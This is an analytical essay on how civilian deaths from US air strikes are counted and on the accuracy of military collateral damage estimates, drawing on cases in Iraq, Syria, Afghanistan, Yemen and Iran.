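Monitoring groups start with what people in the area publish, including local news, social media posts, and videos and photographs of the aftermath. Airwars analysed hundreds of claims of civilian harm from open sources for its study of the 2025 American campaign in Yemen, according to Middle East Eye's *'Unprecedented' civilian death toll in Yemen from US air strikes in 2025*. Researchers combine claims about the same event into one incident, so that ten posts about one strike are not counted as ten strikes.

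The organisation then grades each incident by the strength of its evidence. An incident is "confirmed" if the military responsible has accepted it, "fair" if at least two credible sources report it, and "weak" if only one does. It is "contested" if sources blame different forces. If sources disagree about how many civilians died, the organisation records a range. Readers can therefore leave out the weaker claims or use only the lower figures.

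Open-source counts can still be too high. Armed groups have reason to exaggerate civilian deaths and to describe their own dead as civilians, and people living under their control may be afraid to contradict them. Several reports can repeat the same rumour, which makes weak evidence look well supported. When several air forces are bombing the same city, witnesses may blame the wrong one. The Department of War says that information from outside organisations, taken alone, "can be incomplete or inaccurate", and that its own staff can use intelligence and planning data that others cannot see.

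These concerns are reasonable, but they do not show that the official count is more accurate. Open-source counts can also be too low, because there may be nothing online to find if a strike kills everyone in a house or the area has no internet access. The military also doesn't always use the information it requests. Airwars found that the coalition sometimes closed cases before the information arrived, or failed to reopen them afterwards.

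### Going to the site

Investigators on the ground can answer questions that video and social media can't. They find the point of impact, photograph the wreckage and interview survivors and neighbours. They then check the names of the dead against death certificates, identity documents and hospital records.

Strikes on an electricity substation in Mosul in April 2015 show how much a site visit can change the count. Airwars submitted an allegation that the strikes had killed dozens of people who were trying to rescue others. The military identified the strikes but rejected the allegation, partly because a witness said the third bomb fell a quarter of an hour after the second and did not explode, which did not match military records. Khan visited the site and found that the strikes had killed at least 18 civilians and wounded more than a dozen others. The military then accepted the 18 deaths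 but none of the injuries. The original allegation may have overstated the deaths, but the military's initial count of zero was much further from what Khan found.

Ground investigations are slow, and investigators often cannot reach the site during the fighting. When they arrive, survivors may have moved away and neighbours may remember the date wrongly. New York Times reporters visited the sites of nearly 100 incidents and counted nearly twice as many civilian deaths as the military had. However, they could both pinpoint the impact and interview witnesses in only 35 cases.

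Investigators also tend to go where they have heard that people died. Their findings can show how many deaths the military missed at those sites, but not how many civilians an average strike kills, because investigators rarely visit the sites of strikes that killed nobody.

### Deciding who was a civilian

People who agree on how many died in a strike may still disagree about how many were civilians. In March 2019 American strikes at Baghuz, in Syria, killed about 80 people. Central Command said that 16 were fighters and four were civilians. It did not classify the other 60 as civilians, partly because women and children in Islamic State sometimes took up arms. The strikes killed between four and 64 civilians, depending on how those 60 are counted.

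Independent investigators also have to make such choices. The New York Times left the wives and children of Islamic State fighters out of its count because their details were hard to verify. Most of these relatives would legally be civilians, so this probably made the count too low. Additional Protocol I, by contrast, requires that people be considered civilians when their status is in doubt.

Military reviewers sometimes recorded no civilian deaths because the evidence was uncertain. In November 2016, a fire engine stopped about ten metres from a target near Mosul University just before a second bomb landed. Reviewers later saw three men walk away, although the original allegation was that four people lay motionless. The reviewing officer added that, even if someone had died, there was too little information to tell whether that person was a civilian.

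Misclassifying civilians as fighters can make a wrong forecast look accurate. If planners mistake a family for fighters and reviewers accept the same identification after the strike, both the estimate and the count of civilian deaths leave the family out.

American strikes on boats that the government accuses of carrying drugs raise this issue on a larger scale. *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's figures for 2025 include no civilian deaths from the campaign. That total depends on whether the people aboard were civilians, and video and site investigations cannot settle that question if the dispute is about the law. Anyone comparing forecasts with outcomes for these strikes would need to decide who counts as a civilian independently of the planners.

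### The count for Yemen in 2025

The methods can be compared using the American campaign of about seven weeks in spring 2025 against the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of northern Yemen. By February 2026 the Department of War had accepted causing 153 civilian deaths in three incidents: five in Sanaa on 6 April, 80 at the port of Ras Isa on 17 April and 68 at a detention centre near Saada on 28 April. It was still assessing 15 other incidents.

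Airwars had referred all three accepted incidents to the military. Its own count for the campaign is at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents. Other organisations have produced different totals:

- Yeni Yemen's *International Report* gives a count of 131 by ACLED, a research group that records violent events around the world.
- DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Admits To Committing Major Civilian Massacres in Yemen Last Year*, cites a count of at least 238 by the Yemen Data Project.
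- Mwatana for Human Rights' *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026) counts 213 deaths in 46 incidents, but over the longer period from December 2023 to May 2025.

The independent counts are sometimes lower than the official one or close to it. ACLED's total is lower than the Pentagon's, and so was Airwars' initial count of three or four deaths for the Sanaa strike. For Ras Isa, Airwars' minimum of 84 was close to the official 80. The independent counts also differ from each other. Mwatana, a Yemeni organisation that did research inside the country, listed more incidents over 18 months than Airwars did over seven weeks, but counted fewer deaths. So at least one of the two must be wrong about how many people died in some incidents, or about which incidents to include.

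Agreement between the sources is weaker confirmation than it looks. The military did not visit the sites or interview witnesses, because the Houthis contested the area. It relied on intelligence, imagery and open-source reporting, which Airwars also uses. The findings in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) exactly match the official figures of 80 and 68 for the two deadliest strikes, but they appeared about a month after the Pentagon's figures became public.

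This dependence also rules out a common way of estimating how many incidents nobody has recorded. If two people compile lists independently, and eight of the ten incidents on the second list are also on the first, the first list probably covers about 80% of all incidents. In Yemen, the Pentagon accepted three incidents, all of which Airwars had referred to it, so the lists were bound to overlap and the overlap doesn't show that Airwars' list is complete.

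The three accepted incidents account for a tenth of those on Airwars' list but about two thirds of the deaths. If Airwars' total is roughly right, the other 27 or so killed about 70 people, an average of two or three each. Small incidents like these matter most for testing forecasts of zero, and the official count has so far left them out.

Researchers would also need to agree on the number of strikes. Airwars puts the number in the campaign at more than 1,000, while ACLED counted 461, perhaps because it groups several bombs into one attack. The official death toll comes to about 0.15 civilians per strike using the higher count and 0.33 using the lower. A test of calibration has to define a strike the same way for the forecasts and the outcomes.

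The table in the Pentagon's report lists 68 people killed and 47 injured near Saada, but the text below it swaps the two numbers. The report's overall total of 153 deaths matches the table. The error could mislead anyone building a dataset from the report.

Official counts can also change years later. The same report adds eight civilian deaths from a ground operation in Iraq in January 2018, which the military assessed using site visits and witness interviews. It also adds a teenage boy to the two civilians the military had already acknowledged killing in a strike in Somalia that April. In that case, reviewers went back to the footage after outside groups sent new information.

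### Gaps in the records

Even the assessments the military did carry out are hard to study as a group. Hathaway and Khan found that many files lacked attachments and that staff had never entered some records into a formal system. The forms had no standard fields for why civilians died. In 2023 the government produced a court index covering 130 of the records, and Khan found missing or incomplete documents for 68 of the incidents.

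The Pentagon's 2022 civilian protection plan included a new database to fix this by storing every command's reports of civilian harm in a standard format. The database never went into service, so Turse's report that the Pentagon scrapped it does not mean that the military destroyed an existing archive. According to DoD OIG, the Army had completed three of five planned test versions and was due to deliver the database on 1 October 2025. Users who tried it found serious problems with its data management and interfaces and could not use it. The Army then stopped paying for the work.

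The database was meant to support the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon set up in 2023 to help commands prevent and investigate civilian harm. Turse reports that the Center went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, while it was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Officials told him that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents, such as the February 2026 attack on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

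Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the inspector general that the Center still had full-time staff and therefore met its legal obligations. He also rejected a recommendation to write a plan for complying with the law. The inspector general disagreed, pointing out that the law also requires uniform standards for recording data on civilian casualties.

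## What comparisons of estimates with outcomes have found

By 2018, the US military had still not calibrated its formal estimates of civilian casualties against actual outcomes. In Just Security that year, Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser, and Ryan Goodman, a law professor, called for a study comparing the two. They argued that the military could protect more people by raising any estimates that proved too low in some situations, and that if estimates proved too high, commanders would no longer pass up strikes for fear of unlikely casualties.

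Lewis and Goodman suspected that the estimates were more often too low than too high. They thought the military's low casualty counts were a sign that it had trouble anticipating harm, since outside reports of deaths sometimes surprised it. They also suggested that Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies AI to intelligence data, could help improve the estimates. But a learning algorithm would need the same records as a human researcher.

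### The missing study

Lewis had asked for such a test before, in the Joint Civilian Casualty Study, which he and Sarah Sewall wrote for the Joint Staff in 2010. Defense Daily reports that the study called on the military to validate its estimation tools with real-world data. The study's report, *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, drew on two research trips to Afghanistan and on the coalition's casualty database. The researchers found, for example, that incidents of civilian harm were about three times as likely when coalition forces operated alone as when they worked with Afghan forces, a comparison that did not require pre-strike estimates.

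One recommendation was that commanders' displays list civilian casualties as "unknown", instead of zero, until someone has assessed the damage. Otherwise a lack of reports can look like a finding that nobody was hurt. A default of zero would also distort any later test of the estimates, because every unexamined strike with an estimate of zero would count as a correct forecast.

In January 2021 Lewis told Defense Daily that the military had still not calibrated its estimates because nobody championed the work and it had no dedicated resources. The 2010 report had described a similar problem, that no person or organisation in the Pentagon was responsible for assessing civilian casualties as a whole.

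Five months later, the Pentagon gave a different answer. It told Defense Daily that it routinely updates the method with "weapons and strike analysis" and does not need statistics on how well its estimation software works in operations. Weapons analysis can improve part of the estimate, because engineers can measure how far fragments fly and check the collateral effects radius against the results. But the estimate also depends on how many people are inside the radius, and weapons tests can't show how many families are sheltering in a house in Mosul. Strike analysis could fill that gap if it included reliable counts of the dead, but the military rarely had such counts in Iraq and Syria.

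Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, reports that Lewis tried to analyse the military's casualty assessments as a group for a 2018 Joint Chiefs study, but that the final version left out almost all of his findings. The Pentagon may have tested its estimates since 2021, or in secret, but outsiders have had to work from partial evidence.

### The case that the estimates work

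The main public evidence in favour of the estimates comes from Gregory McNeal, a law professor at Pepperdine University. His 2011 Lawfare article, *Guest Post*, summarises his paper *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*. It reports that when staff had followed the estimation method, fewer than 1% of Central Command's planned operations harmed civilians. It attributes 70% of the harmful incidents to misidentified targets and 22% to weapons that malfunctioned. In the remaining 8%, commanders had expected civilian casualties and decided that the military advantage outweighed them.

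Taken at face value, this is a very good record. In Afghanistan around 2010, any planned strike expected to cause even one civilian casualty needed approval from the defense secretary or someone more senior, so most planned strikes there were probably forecast to cause none. If more than 99% of them harmed no civilians, that forecast was nearly always right.

The same figures suggest that planners rarely foresaw the harm that occurred. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 planned operations harmed civilians. On McNeal's breakdown, commanders would have knowingly accepted the harm in about eight of them, and the harm in the other 92 would have been unexpected. If those 92 incidents killed five people each, the estimates would have missed 460 deaths. McNeal's figures give the share of operations that harmed civilians but not the number of people harmed, so they don't show whether the average estimate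 was right.

His sources include field interviews, training materials, press accounts, leaked documents and records that the government released in lawsuits. The summary does not include the source of the percentages or the number of operations they cover. Only the military would know how many operations it had planned and why each one went wrong, so the figures almost certainly come from its own records. They would therefore leave out any harm the military did not notice. If it noticed half of its harmful strikes, "fewer than 1%" would become "fewer than 2%", and if it noticed one in ten, "fewer than 10%". Detection may have been better in Afghanistan than in the later war against Islamic State, because the United States had far more troops on the ground there.

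McNeal's figure also leaves out attacks in support of troops under fire. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* reports that these attacks caused most of the air incidents that harmed civilians in Afghanistan. Air attacks accounted for 60% of the civilian deaths that US forces caused there between 2007 and mid-2009. The rate of harm from planned operations could be low even though air attacks caused most of these deaths.

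McNeal describes one force that did learn from outcomes, a special operations task force in Afghanistan. It noticed that civilian casualties were more likely when aircraft supporting troops struck walled compounds. Its commander restricted such strikes, and McNeal writes that the number of incidents fell dramatically. Spotting the pattern required keeping track of where civilians were dying, but not a full calibration study.

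Khan reports that the Pentagon's inspector general also judged the targeting process sound in a May 2021 evaluation, released in redacted form. But a review of policies and procedures can establish only that the military has a careful method, which can still produce estimates of civilian harm that are too low.

### Every strike in three places

*The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017) comes closest to using a fair sample of strikes. The two journalists chose three places in northern Iraq that Islamic State had held: the centre of the small town of Shura, the centre of Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood of eastern Mosul. They visited the site of every air strike they could identify from the period of Islamic State control, 103 in all, whether or not anyone had reported deaths there.

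The investigators worked street by street and compared satellite images from before and after the strikes to avoid missing any strikes. They left out buildings that ground fighting had damaged or that residents had demolished in revenge. At each site they looked for bomb fragments and for signs of Islamic State fighters, such as weapons, literature and human remains. They interviewed hundreds of people and checked every reported death with local officials, security forces or health workers.

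About one in five strikes killed civilians. In Qaiyara, 13 of 40 strikes killed 43 people, while the coalition had acknowledged a single civilian death in or near the town.

Some of the strikes were Iraqi, so Khan and Gopal gave the coordinates to US Air Force analysts, who compared them with the coalition's log. The analysts counted a strike as probably the coalition's if the log had one within 50 metres. This test was strict because the log was unreliable. For example, the nearest logged strike to Qaiyara's water plant was 600 metres away, although the coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the plant. Khan and Gopal therefore also calculated the rate for strikes within 600 metres of a logged one.

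| Strikes counted | Number | Deadly strikes | Civilian deaths | Share deadly | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 m of a logged strike | 30 | 6 | at least 21 | 20% | 0.7 |
| Within 600 m of a logged strike | 65 | 15 | at least 54 | 23% | 0.8 |
| Coalition's own figures for Iraq | over 14,000 | 89 | 466 | 0.6% | 0.03 |

The coalition reported that one strike in 157, or 0.6%, killed civilians, so the rate found on the ground was 31 times as high. The coalition's rate would also fit McNeal's description of "less than 1%". Such a low figure in military records is therefore weak evidence that the true figure is low.

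Thirty strikes is a small sample. If it were random, six deadly strikes would be consistent with a true rate of about 10% to 37%. Even 10% is about 15 times the official rate, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

The choice of places matters more, because all three were built-up areas, while the coalition's 14,000 strikes were spread across the country and presumably included many in open desert. Part of the 31-fold difference may therefore be a real difference between towns and countryside. The comparison within the sample avoids this problem. Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), an interview with the two journalists, reports 75 civilian deaths across the 103 strikes. The coalition had acknowledged none of them, including the 21 deaths from strikes within 50 metres of a logged strike.

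Khan and Gopal had reasons to think their rate understated the rate for Iraq as a whole. They left out western Mosul, where the fighting was probably deadliest, and all strikes after December 2016, when more commanders gained the power to order strikes. Gopal told Airwars that the coalition also had better informants in the region they surveyed than in Anbar province, because a large local tribe had long been friendly to the United States. The families of Islamic State members had fled or were in camps, so the survey probably missed deaths among their children.

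At the time, the coalition thought outside counts were too high. Its former commander, Stephen Townsend, wrote that critics often relied on scant information from questionable sources. That is a fair concern about reports gathered from a distance, but it applies much less to people who dug through the rubble. Jeffrey Harrigian, the general who ran the air campaign, told Khan and Gopal that an accurate picture would require both the military's view from above and interviews on the ground.

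The survey measured only outcomes, because nobody has published the pre-strike estimates for these 103 sites. The American limit on expected casualties was zero for most targets for much of this period, so many of the coalition strikes probably had an estimate of zero or no formal estimate. If so, strikes that planners expected to kill nobody killed an average of about 0.7 civilians each. The military could easily check this for the 30 sites it has already matched to its log. Releasing those estimates would allow a small calibration test against the survey's results.

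### The Civilian Casualty Files

Khan then filed freedom of information requests for the military's full assessments of allegations about strikes like these, because the coalition published only a sentence or so about each one. She sued in June 2018 when the military did not hand over the assessments. By December 2021 the New York Times had received 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments. Fewer than 20 had been public before. The newspaper released most of the assessments it received as the Civilian Casualty Files, which Hathaway and Khan later analysed.

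Between late 2016 and June 2021, reporters visited the sites of 60 incidents that the military had judged credible and about three dozen that it had rejected or not yet assessed. Their main purpose was to check the military's assessments, so they visited only sites where civilians had allegedly been harmed, not a random sample of all American strikes.

The finding that the civilian toll was nearly double the official one applies to only about 63% of the allegations that the military accepted as credible. The other 37% came from earlier ground investigations by journalists or charities, and Khan found that the official toll in those cases roughly matched the outside count. If incidents in both groups had the same average official toll, the overall toll for credible cases would be about 1.6 times the official figure.

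The doubling also leaves out deaths in incidents that the military wrongly rejected or never heard about, because the official count for those is zero. The military's total for air strikes against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria was then 1,417 civilian deaths, and doubling that would not give the true toll. Khan concluded that nobody could determine the full number, only that it was far higher.

### Low counts and low estimates

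An official death count that is too low doesn't prove that the military underestimated civilian deaths before the strike, although these findings are often read that way. Either the count or the estimate can be too low when the other is right. For example, if a military expects a strike to kill four civilians, and it kills four but the military finds only one body, the count is too low even though the forecast was correct.

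The files contain a few cases where all or most of the numbers are known.

| Strike | Expected beforehand | Military's count | Count on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawija, Iraq, June 2015 | 0 | up to 70 | not given |
| Tokhar, Syria, July 2016 | no civilians present | 7 to 24 | over 120 |
| Zerai, Mosul, January 2017 | 0 | 0 at first | 16 |

At Hawija, where Dutch aircraft bombed a car-bomb factory in a strike planned by Americans, the military's investigation recorded many civilian casualties. Even if that count was exactly right, the estimate made before the strike was badly wrong. At Tokhar, both the estimate and the military's later count were wrong. Special operations forces believed they had killed 85 fighters at three staging areas, but villagers told reporters the buildings were houses where families had gathered to shelter from the fighting. In Zerai, a neighbourhood of Mosul,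 the military first rejected the allegation of civilian deaths based on 82 seconds of video, and it did not acknowledge the deaths until September 2020.

Sometimes the official count was low, regardless of the estimate, because the military left out deaths it already knew about. In September 2015 the coalition bombed two homes in Mosul that it had mistaken for an Islamic State headquarters, killing four members of the Razzo family. Khan and Gopal report that the coalition internally judged the allegation credible the following month but left the deaths out of its public total for more than a year.

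The doubling in the Civilian Casualty Files and the 31-fold gap in the Iraq survey are therefore evidence about official counts, and only indirectly about the estimates. They undermine the argument that the estimates must be good because the military has recorded so few deaths, which is the weakness in McNeal's figures. Direct evidence that estimates were too low comes from a few cases like the three in the table.

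Lewis and Goodman argue that if the military's counts of civilian casualties are generally too low, its estimates presumably are too, because commanders form their expectations from past results. This is plausible for a commander's intuition, but less so for the formal estimate, because the worksheet has no entry for past casualties. Low counts cannot directly lower the formal estimate, but they can keep people from noticing that it should be higher. The counts and estimates probably also share a source of error, since a camera that cannot detect people under a roof will miss them both before and after a strike.

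### Between 6% and 96%

The files don't show how often strikes with an estimate of zero killed civilians, because there are no files for strikes that nobody reported.

In a hypothetical example, a military carries out 1,000 strikes that it estimated would kill no civilians. It receives allegations about 100 of them, checks each one thoroughly, and finds that 60 killed civilians. The share of all 1,000 estimates that were wrong could be anywhere from 6% (60 strikes) to 96% (960 strikes), depending on how many of the 900 unchecked strikes also killed civilians. It would therefore be wrong to report that 60% of the estimates had failed, since that figure covers only the strikes that were checked.

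In general, if a military carries out N strikes, checks n of them and finds that k were deadly, then

k ÷ N ≤ true share ≤ (k + N − n) ÷ N.

The gap between the two limits equals the share of strikes that nobody checked, here 90%. Investigating the same 100 strikes more carefully would not narrow it.

The unchecked strikes were probably no deadlier than the checked ones, because people are more likely to make an allegation when a strike has killed someone. If so, the share cannot be above 60%. This assumption could fail where a strike killed everyone who might have reported it, or where survivors had no internet access. Even the narrower range of 6% to 60% would leave a commander with little idea of whether to trust an estimate of zero.

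A small random check would help much more. If investigators picked 100 of the 900 unchecked strikes at random and found that ten were deadly, they could estimate that about 90 of the 900 were. That would bring the total to about 150 deadly strikes, or 15% of all strikes. Allowing for chance, the true share would probably lie between 11% and 22%.

The average number of deaths per strike, which calibration depends on, is even harder to estimate than the share of strikes that were deadly. If the 60 strikes known to be deadly killed 180 people, the average for all 1,000 strikes is at least 0.18. The data give no upper limit, because any of the 900 unchecked strikes could have killed a hundred people.

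The share of strikes actually assessed was no higher than in the example. By November 2017 the coalition had carried out more than 27,500 strikes in Iraq and Syria. Even if each of the 2,866 assessments had concerned a different strike, they would have covered only about a tenth of the strikes.

A full calibration curve would also need strikes with estimates above zero, and the files are unreliable evidence about those too. A strike that planners expected to kill four people but that killed nobody would rarely lead to an allegation, and so would rarely have a file. Leaving out such strikes raises the average toll in the files at each level of the estimate, while missed bodies and wrongly rejected allegations lower it. Nobody knows the size of either error, so researchers cannot calculate the net effect.

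Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, written by former service members, raises the related objection that focusing on operations that went wrong can distort the sense of scale, because it neglects those in which precautions succeeded. The objection holds for the files but not for the survey of the 103 sites, which included every strike that Khan and Gopal could find, successful or not.

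### Which way the errors run

Where investigators have established both the forecast and the death toll, the forecast has usually been too low, sometimes by dozens of deaths. An estimate of zero can only err by being too low. The cases are still informative because the errors were large and planning did not prevent them. The strikes at Hawija and Zerai were prepared in advance, and planners had time to make proper estimates.

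There is very little evidence about the accuracy of estimates above zero. Hathaway and Khan describe a case from early 2017 in which planners saw three children on the roof of a house in Mosul and added them to the casualty worksheet before the strike. Reporters who later visited the site found that 12 civilians had died. This shows that an estimate above zero can also be much too low, though one strike cannot establish a pattern.

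Lewis told Defense Daily that strikes on buildings were a systematic problem because they kept causing casualties that nobody had anticipated when approving them. The evidence from Iraq and Syria fits this, and it supports a presumption that estimates of zero were too low on average for strikes on buildings in towns where civilians were still living. It is much weaker evidence about strikes on vehicles in open country or ships at sea, or about later wars in which the military may have used different tables.

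Comparing expected with actual deaths is also a poor test of the formal method when the strike was hurried. According to Khan, the overwhelming majority of strikes against Islamic State were "dynamic", meaning that crews found and attacked the target within minutes or hours. Crews were then more likely to rely on a quick look at a video feed than on a full estimate. The March 2017 bombing in Mosul's Jadida district, the deadliest incident that the military has admitted in that war, was a dynamic strike. The general who approved it said that planners had not made even an informal estimate for the building just beforehand, partly because snipers on the second floor were an immediate threat to Iraqi troops. The 105 deaths are evidence of how wrong a commander's expectations can be, but they are not evidence of an error in the formal method.

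Estimates that are too high would be much harder to find, because nobody makes an allegation when a strike kills no civilians, so no file is opened. Such overestimates may have occurred in Shura. Khan told Airwars that most of the air strikes there came as Iraqi forces were retaking the town, after most civilians had left. An analyst who used the standard population density for a small Iraqi town would have predicted casualties in empty houses, unless someone had reported that the residents were gone.

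The largest overestimates may be for strikes that never took place. If planners call off an attack because their tables give a figure of 30 people for a school that is actually empty, there is no damage to inspect or death toll to compare with that figure.

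## Errors in the information an estimate is built on

An estimate of civilian casualties can be wrong because of errors in the model or in the facts that planners feed into it. The model consists of blast radii, casualty factors and population tables. The facts include what each building is for, who is inside and whether anything there might explode.

Suppose planners believe that the building next to their target is a warehouse. The weapon's effects reach 10,000 square feet of it, the table gives 0.5 people per 1,000 square feet, and the casualty factor is 1, so the estimate is five. But the building is now a school, with ten people per 1,000 square feet, and the strike kills or injures 80 of the 100 people inside. With the right facts, the same model would have given an estimate of 100. The error in the forecast has two parts:

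actual − forecast = (actual − forecast from correct facts) + (forecast from correct facts − forecast)

80 − 5 = (80 − 100) + (100 − 5)

The model's error raised the casualty estimate by 20, while the wrong label lowered it by 95. If engineers corrected only the model, so that it predicted harm to exactly 80% of the people within reach, the estimate for the supposed warehouse would fall from five to four, making the forecast less accurate.

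### Causes in the files and at the sites

In a New York Times investigation, Khan compared the causes of civilian harm in the military's files on Iraq and Syria with the causes reporters found at the sites they visited.

| Cause | Military's files | Sites visited | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians not detected | about a fifth | 37% | incidents |
| Target misidentified | 4% | 17% | incidents |
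| Secondary explosions | nearly a third | half | casualties |

Hathaway and Khan treat civilians who enter the target area after a crew has released the weapon as a separate cause.

The two columns differ mainly because the military is best at detecting the errors its cameras can see. If a car drives into view while a bomb is falling, the strike video will probably show it. The video won't show that a target was misidentified, so that error may be discovered only when someone goes to the house and asks who lived there.

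If reviewers recognise some causes of civilian harm more often than others, their list of causes can be badly distorted. Suppose that late arrivals explain 20 harmful strikes and misidentification explains another 20, but reviewers recognise 18 of the first group and only four of the second. Misidentification would then account for 18% of recorded cases, although it caused half of the harmful strikes, and an air force that set its priorities from these records would neglect it.

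The choice of sites may explain part of the difference. Reporters also visited places where the military had rejected the allegation, and misidentification may be more common there because reviewers saw nothing wrong. Chance is a less likely explanation. Even if the site figures covered only the 60 incidents that the military had accepted, a result of 17% from a random sample of that size would be consistent with a true rate of about 9% to 28%, well above 4%.

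The 4% is also hard to reconcile with the military's other statements. Both public versions of its instruction attribute most collateral damage incidents to misidentification, and McNeal's figure for Central Command was 70%. His breakdown has no separate category for undetected civilians, so it may include some of them under misidentification. If no incident falls into both categories, adding them gives about 24% in the files and 54% at the sites. The total from the sites is much closer to McNeal's figure.

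### Children classed as passing through

Before a strike in West Mosul in March 2016, American personnel noticed children but classed them as passing through. The military's estimate of civilian harm leaves out passers-by, so children classed this way would not be counted. The military later accepted that the strike had killed ten civilians. New York Times reporters who investigated at the site found 21 deaths.

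The camera recorded the children in this case, and the error was in how the video was interpreted. A child crossing a yard looks much the same on video whether she lives in the house or is on her way somewhere else. If she lives there, the building probably also contains adults and other children who do not appear on the video. If planners thought there was an even chance that the children belonged to a household of eight in the target building, the expected number of people at risk would be four. Classing the children as passers-by reduces that number to zero.

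Planners can also rely on someone else's mistaken assurance that no civilians are present. At Baghuz in 2019, according to Hathaway and Khan, the American ground commander had received confirmation that there were no civilians in the strike areas, but it was wrong. After the strike, an analyst wrote in a secure chat, "We just dropped on 50 women and children."

### The aid worker in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone crew fired a missile at a car in Kabul. They believed the driver worked for the Afghan branch of Islamic State and was carrying explosives. Hathaway and Khan report that he was an aid worker for an American charity and that the strike killed ten civilians, including him and seven children in his family.

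The crew had seen the driver but considered him a lawful target, so his expected death did not count as civilian harm. Better predictions of blast effects would not have changed that.

Planners made at least two errors in Kabul. They were wrong about the driver, and they did not expect so many civilians around him. The first error does not fully explain the other nine deaths, because the children would have been civilians and belonged in the estimate even if the driver had been a militant. A record that allows only one cause per incident would leave out one of these errors.

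Forces can also misidentify a building. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 staff and patients. General John Campbell told the Senate that American forces had hit it by mistake.

### Explosives in the house in Jadida

General John Richardson approved the March 2017 bombing that killed 105 civilians in Mosul's Jadida district without a fresh estimate for the building. According to Defense Daily, he said observation of civilian life in the area had indicated a low probability of civilians in the building. Other information given to Central Command conflicted on whether the risk was high.

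Planners did not know that more than 100 people were inside the building, or that Islamic State had planted explosives there. The bomb killed its targets, two snipers, and seems to have worked more or less as intended.

Knowing about either the people or the explosives might have changed the decision. The American worksheet counts everyone in the affected part of a dual-use target as a casualty, so an analyst who knew about the people and treated the building as dual-use could have produced a very high estimate without knowing about the explosives. An analyst who knew only about the explosives would have had reason to worry about the neighbouring houses, but the method would not have quantified that danger.

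It is less clear whether a smaller weapon would have saved anyone, because even a small blast might have set off the explosives. John Emery, who has written about algorithms in targeting, told Defense Daily that the military should have used the smallest possible munition. That would have been sensible with civilians nearby. The strike director said that versions of the bomb designed to cause less collateral damage were among the options, but that his team normally kept them for protected places such as schools and hospitals.

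Secondary explosions account for a large share of casualties partly because a single one can kill so many people. The 105 deaths in Jadida were about 7% of the 1,417 civilian deaths that the military had acknowledged from its air war against Islamic State by late 2021. The bombing of a car-bomb factory at Hawija killed up to 70 more, which brings the combined share of the two bombings to as much as 12%. One more incident can therefore change the shares of casualties a great deal. Shares of incidents are steadier, but they don't show how much harm each cause does.

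### People who arrive after release

A planner's information may be accurate when a weapon is released but out of date when it lands. If a bomb falls for 30 seconds, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can cover more than 400 metres in that time. In November 2016, a fire engine stopped near a target by Mosul University just before the second bomb landed.

Planners can estimate how often a passing car will be in the hazard area at the moment of impact, even though they can't predict which car it will be. Suppose a car passes a target every two minutes and spends five seconds inside the hazard area. The chance that a car is there at impact is 5 ÷ 120, or about 4%. Over 1,000 such strikes, a car would be there in about 42, and if each car carried two people, a calibrated forecast would add 0.08 people to every estimate. The American method adds nothing for passing cars. That is reasonable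 for a commander deciding on one strike on a quiet road, but it makes a long series of estimates too low.

### A school listed as part of a naval base

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. AP (2026) reports that Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and puts the death toll at between 157 and 168.

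The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and planners thought it still did. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cites two unnamed sources who said Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Planners don't list purely military buildings on the casualty worksheet, so this mistake left everyone inside out of the estimate.

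The change of use was visible from above for about a decade. The 2018 and 2019 entries in the timeline below come from American officials quoted in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US reporting. The detail about the play area comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

| Date | Evidence about the building | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Images show the building and the base in one compound | CNN |
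| 2016 | A fence separates them, and the school has its own entrance | CNN |
| 2017 | A play area appears on Google Earth | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| 2018 | Images show brightly coloured walls and a football pitch | 凤凰网 |
| 2019 | US analysts notice the changes and record them | 凤凰网 |
| December 2025 | Images show dozens of people, apparently playing in the courtyard | CNN |

Under the military's 90-day rule on images, any picture taken in December 2025 was still recent enough to use on 28 February. Such a picture could have exposed the error, but only if someone had looked at it and asked whether the building was still part of the base.

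### The warnings about Minab

The analysts' discovery in 2019 never reached the people who needed it. Officials cited by 凤凰网 said the analysts had recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. An unnamed official gave AP a similar account, saying that one analyst had identified the school about seven years earlier but the people developing targets did not know. The two accounts differ on whether one analyst or several noticed the change.

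Senior commanders also disregarded warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, according to unnamed sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Nothing in Cohen's account suggests that the warnings identified the building as a school.

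Wes Bryant, who led civilian harm assessments at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that people at the Pentagon knew the no-strike list was out of date. He said that cuts to the Center had stopped its work on updating the list. If the list had been accurate, the routine no-strike check might have caught the error even though the target database still contained the old label.

Outdated labels can stay in the database for a long time because nobody has a routine reason to recheck them. An unnamed former senior defense official says in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that once a building is in the database, it might not be reviewed again until someone considers attacking it. In that case, staff have to catch every change since the first entry during the review just before a strike, when they have the least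 time.

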